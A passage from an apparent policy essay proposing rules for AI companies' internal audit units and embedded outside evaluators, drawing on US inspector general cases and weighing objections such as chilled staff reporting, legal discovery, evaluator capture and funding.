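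As an invented example of the tradeoff between candour and speed, suppose a company has 12 such lapses a year. The audit unit finds six through its own tests and hears of the other six only from staff. If immediate notice to the regulator deters a third of those staff reports, the unit misses two lapses. The regulator then learns of ten lapses immediately, whereas under the 14-day rule it would learn of all 12, each two weeks later. The 14-day rule looks better for lapses that staff can repair in an afternoon. But if a lapse lets agents do harm in the meantime, the two-week delay could matter more than the two missed cases, which is a good reason to have an exception for continuing dangers.

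The balance also depends on how the unit learns of lapses. If its tests could detect every lapse, it would not need staff to come forward, and immediate notice to the outside body would be the better rule. Few audit units are likely to have such complete tests soon.

### Rules that the inspector general cases suggest

An audit unit should publish the scope of each audit, including the comparisons it leaves out. The Tea Party audit shows that an inconspicuous omission can mislead readers. Transluce has promised to report what access it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. If an audit of an AI company covers only released models, the unit should say so on the first page.

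The unit should also log every request, whether from a manager, a regulator or an evaluator. A log open to both parties would have shown what Issa asked for in the Tea Party audit. Showing each side the other's requests would also ease the suspicion agency officials described in 2014. A request to investigate the chief executive would have to be hidden from the chief executive, so a board committee might hold that part of the log.

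Notice times should be fixed in advance, and neither side should be able to change them alone. Without a fixed time, nobody could prove whether Cuffari delayed over the lost texts out of tact or favour. Mason reportedly changed her briefing rule at the secretary's request. A company's audit unit could agree its notice times with the board and the regulator and publish them.

The outside body should hear the reasons before anyone can remove the head of the unit or end an embedded evaluator's access. Breaking this rule needs to have consequences, since the IGs whom Trump dismissed without notice in 2025 did not get their jobs back. A contract could improve on the statute by keeping the evaluator's access in place until the notice period ends, or by letting the evaluator publish unfinished work if the company ends access early.

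Someone other than management should decide whether a finding must be reported outside the company. After Maguire withheld the Ukraine complaint, Congress gave the IG sole authority to decide which complaints were urgent. Under OpenAI's agreement with Transluce, disputes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee is independent of the company's managers but still part of the organisation, so a regulator would be a better last resort for the most serious disputes.

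Evaluators should not audit work they help to do. Goodfire's job raises the same problem that Greenblatt saw in D'Esposito's joint directive with the Labor Department. An organisation that debugs OpenAI's training may do more for safety than one that writes reports about it, but someone else should evaluate that training.

### Objections

Outside reporting may frighten staff into silence. The Peace Corps' country directors mostly stopped calling their IG after a dispute over records, and AI companies may already have a similar problem. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called breaches of its rules on sensitive information. CNBC reported that two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired because of how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried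 that the company would search their phones. Employees who believe his account will be careful around evaluators, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

Charnock and colleagues warn that staff may censor themselves or move sensitive conversations to channels that evaluators cannot see. Apollo's terms at OpenAI could make this worse. If an employee tells Apollo that a safeguard was off and Apollo cannot confirm it independently, Apollo must ask OpenAI to attest to the claim, and OpenAI might guess who made it. The condition helps keep Apollo from publishing rumours, and Apollo can tell the public if OpenAI declines to attest. But OpenAI could protect itself against rumours just as well by requiring corroboration from records. METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, which would help only if developers also promised not to punish staff for what they said.

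Auditors may also avoid sensitive questions, especially if the answers could reach a regulator that can fine the company. Lawsuits add to the risk. According to Charnock and colleagues, courts may be able to compel disclosure of board minutes and incident reports once a company has shared them with evaluators. An auditor at OpenAI who writes a frank memo now has to consider that lawyers for the state of California may read it.

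A rule for AI companies modeled on the 2006 law on banks' privileged documents would make frank reports safer to share with the outside body. It would also keep some evidence from people with legitimate claims against the company, so it should protect the auditors' assessments and leave the underlying facts open to the courts.

A different risk is that evaluators who share an office with a company's staff for years may come to see things the staff's way. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the embedded team's colleagues who do not work at the company should periodically review the team's findings. They still prefer a continuous presence because AI companies change their systems quickly, so a visitor's conclusions soon go out of date.

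The evaluators are also small organisations, mostly nonprofits, that need funding. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI beyond the cost of computing, equipment and workspace, which protects its independence but means others must cover its staff costs. Accenture has plenty of staff but also a business relationship to protect. A levy on developers, paid out by a regulator, could separate funding from the choice of evaluator, but it would give the regulator influence over the evaluators.

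Finally, a company that controls the timing of a review may invite reviewers when it expects a good result, a possibility Charnock and colleagues raise about one-off assessments. Under Illinois's annual audits, companies will no longer choose whether to be audited in a given year, but they will have time to prepare because the audits are predictable. In the invented case, a company that expected its auditors on 1 April would have checked the monitor in the last week of March.
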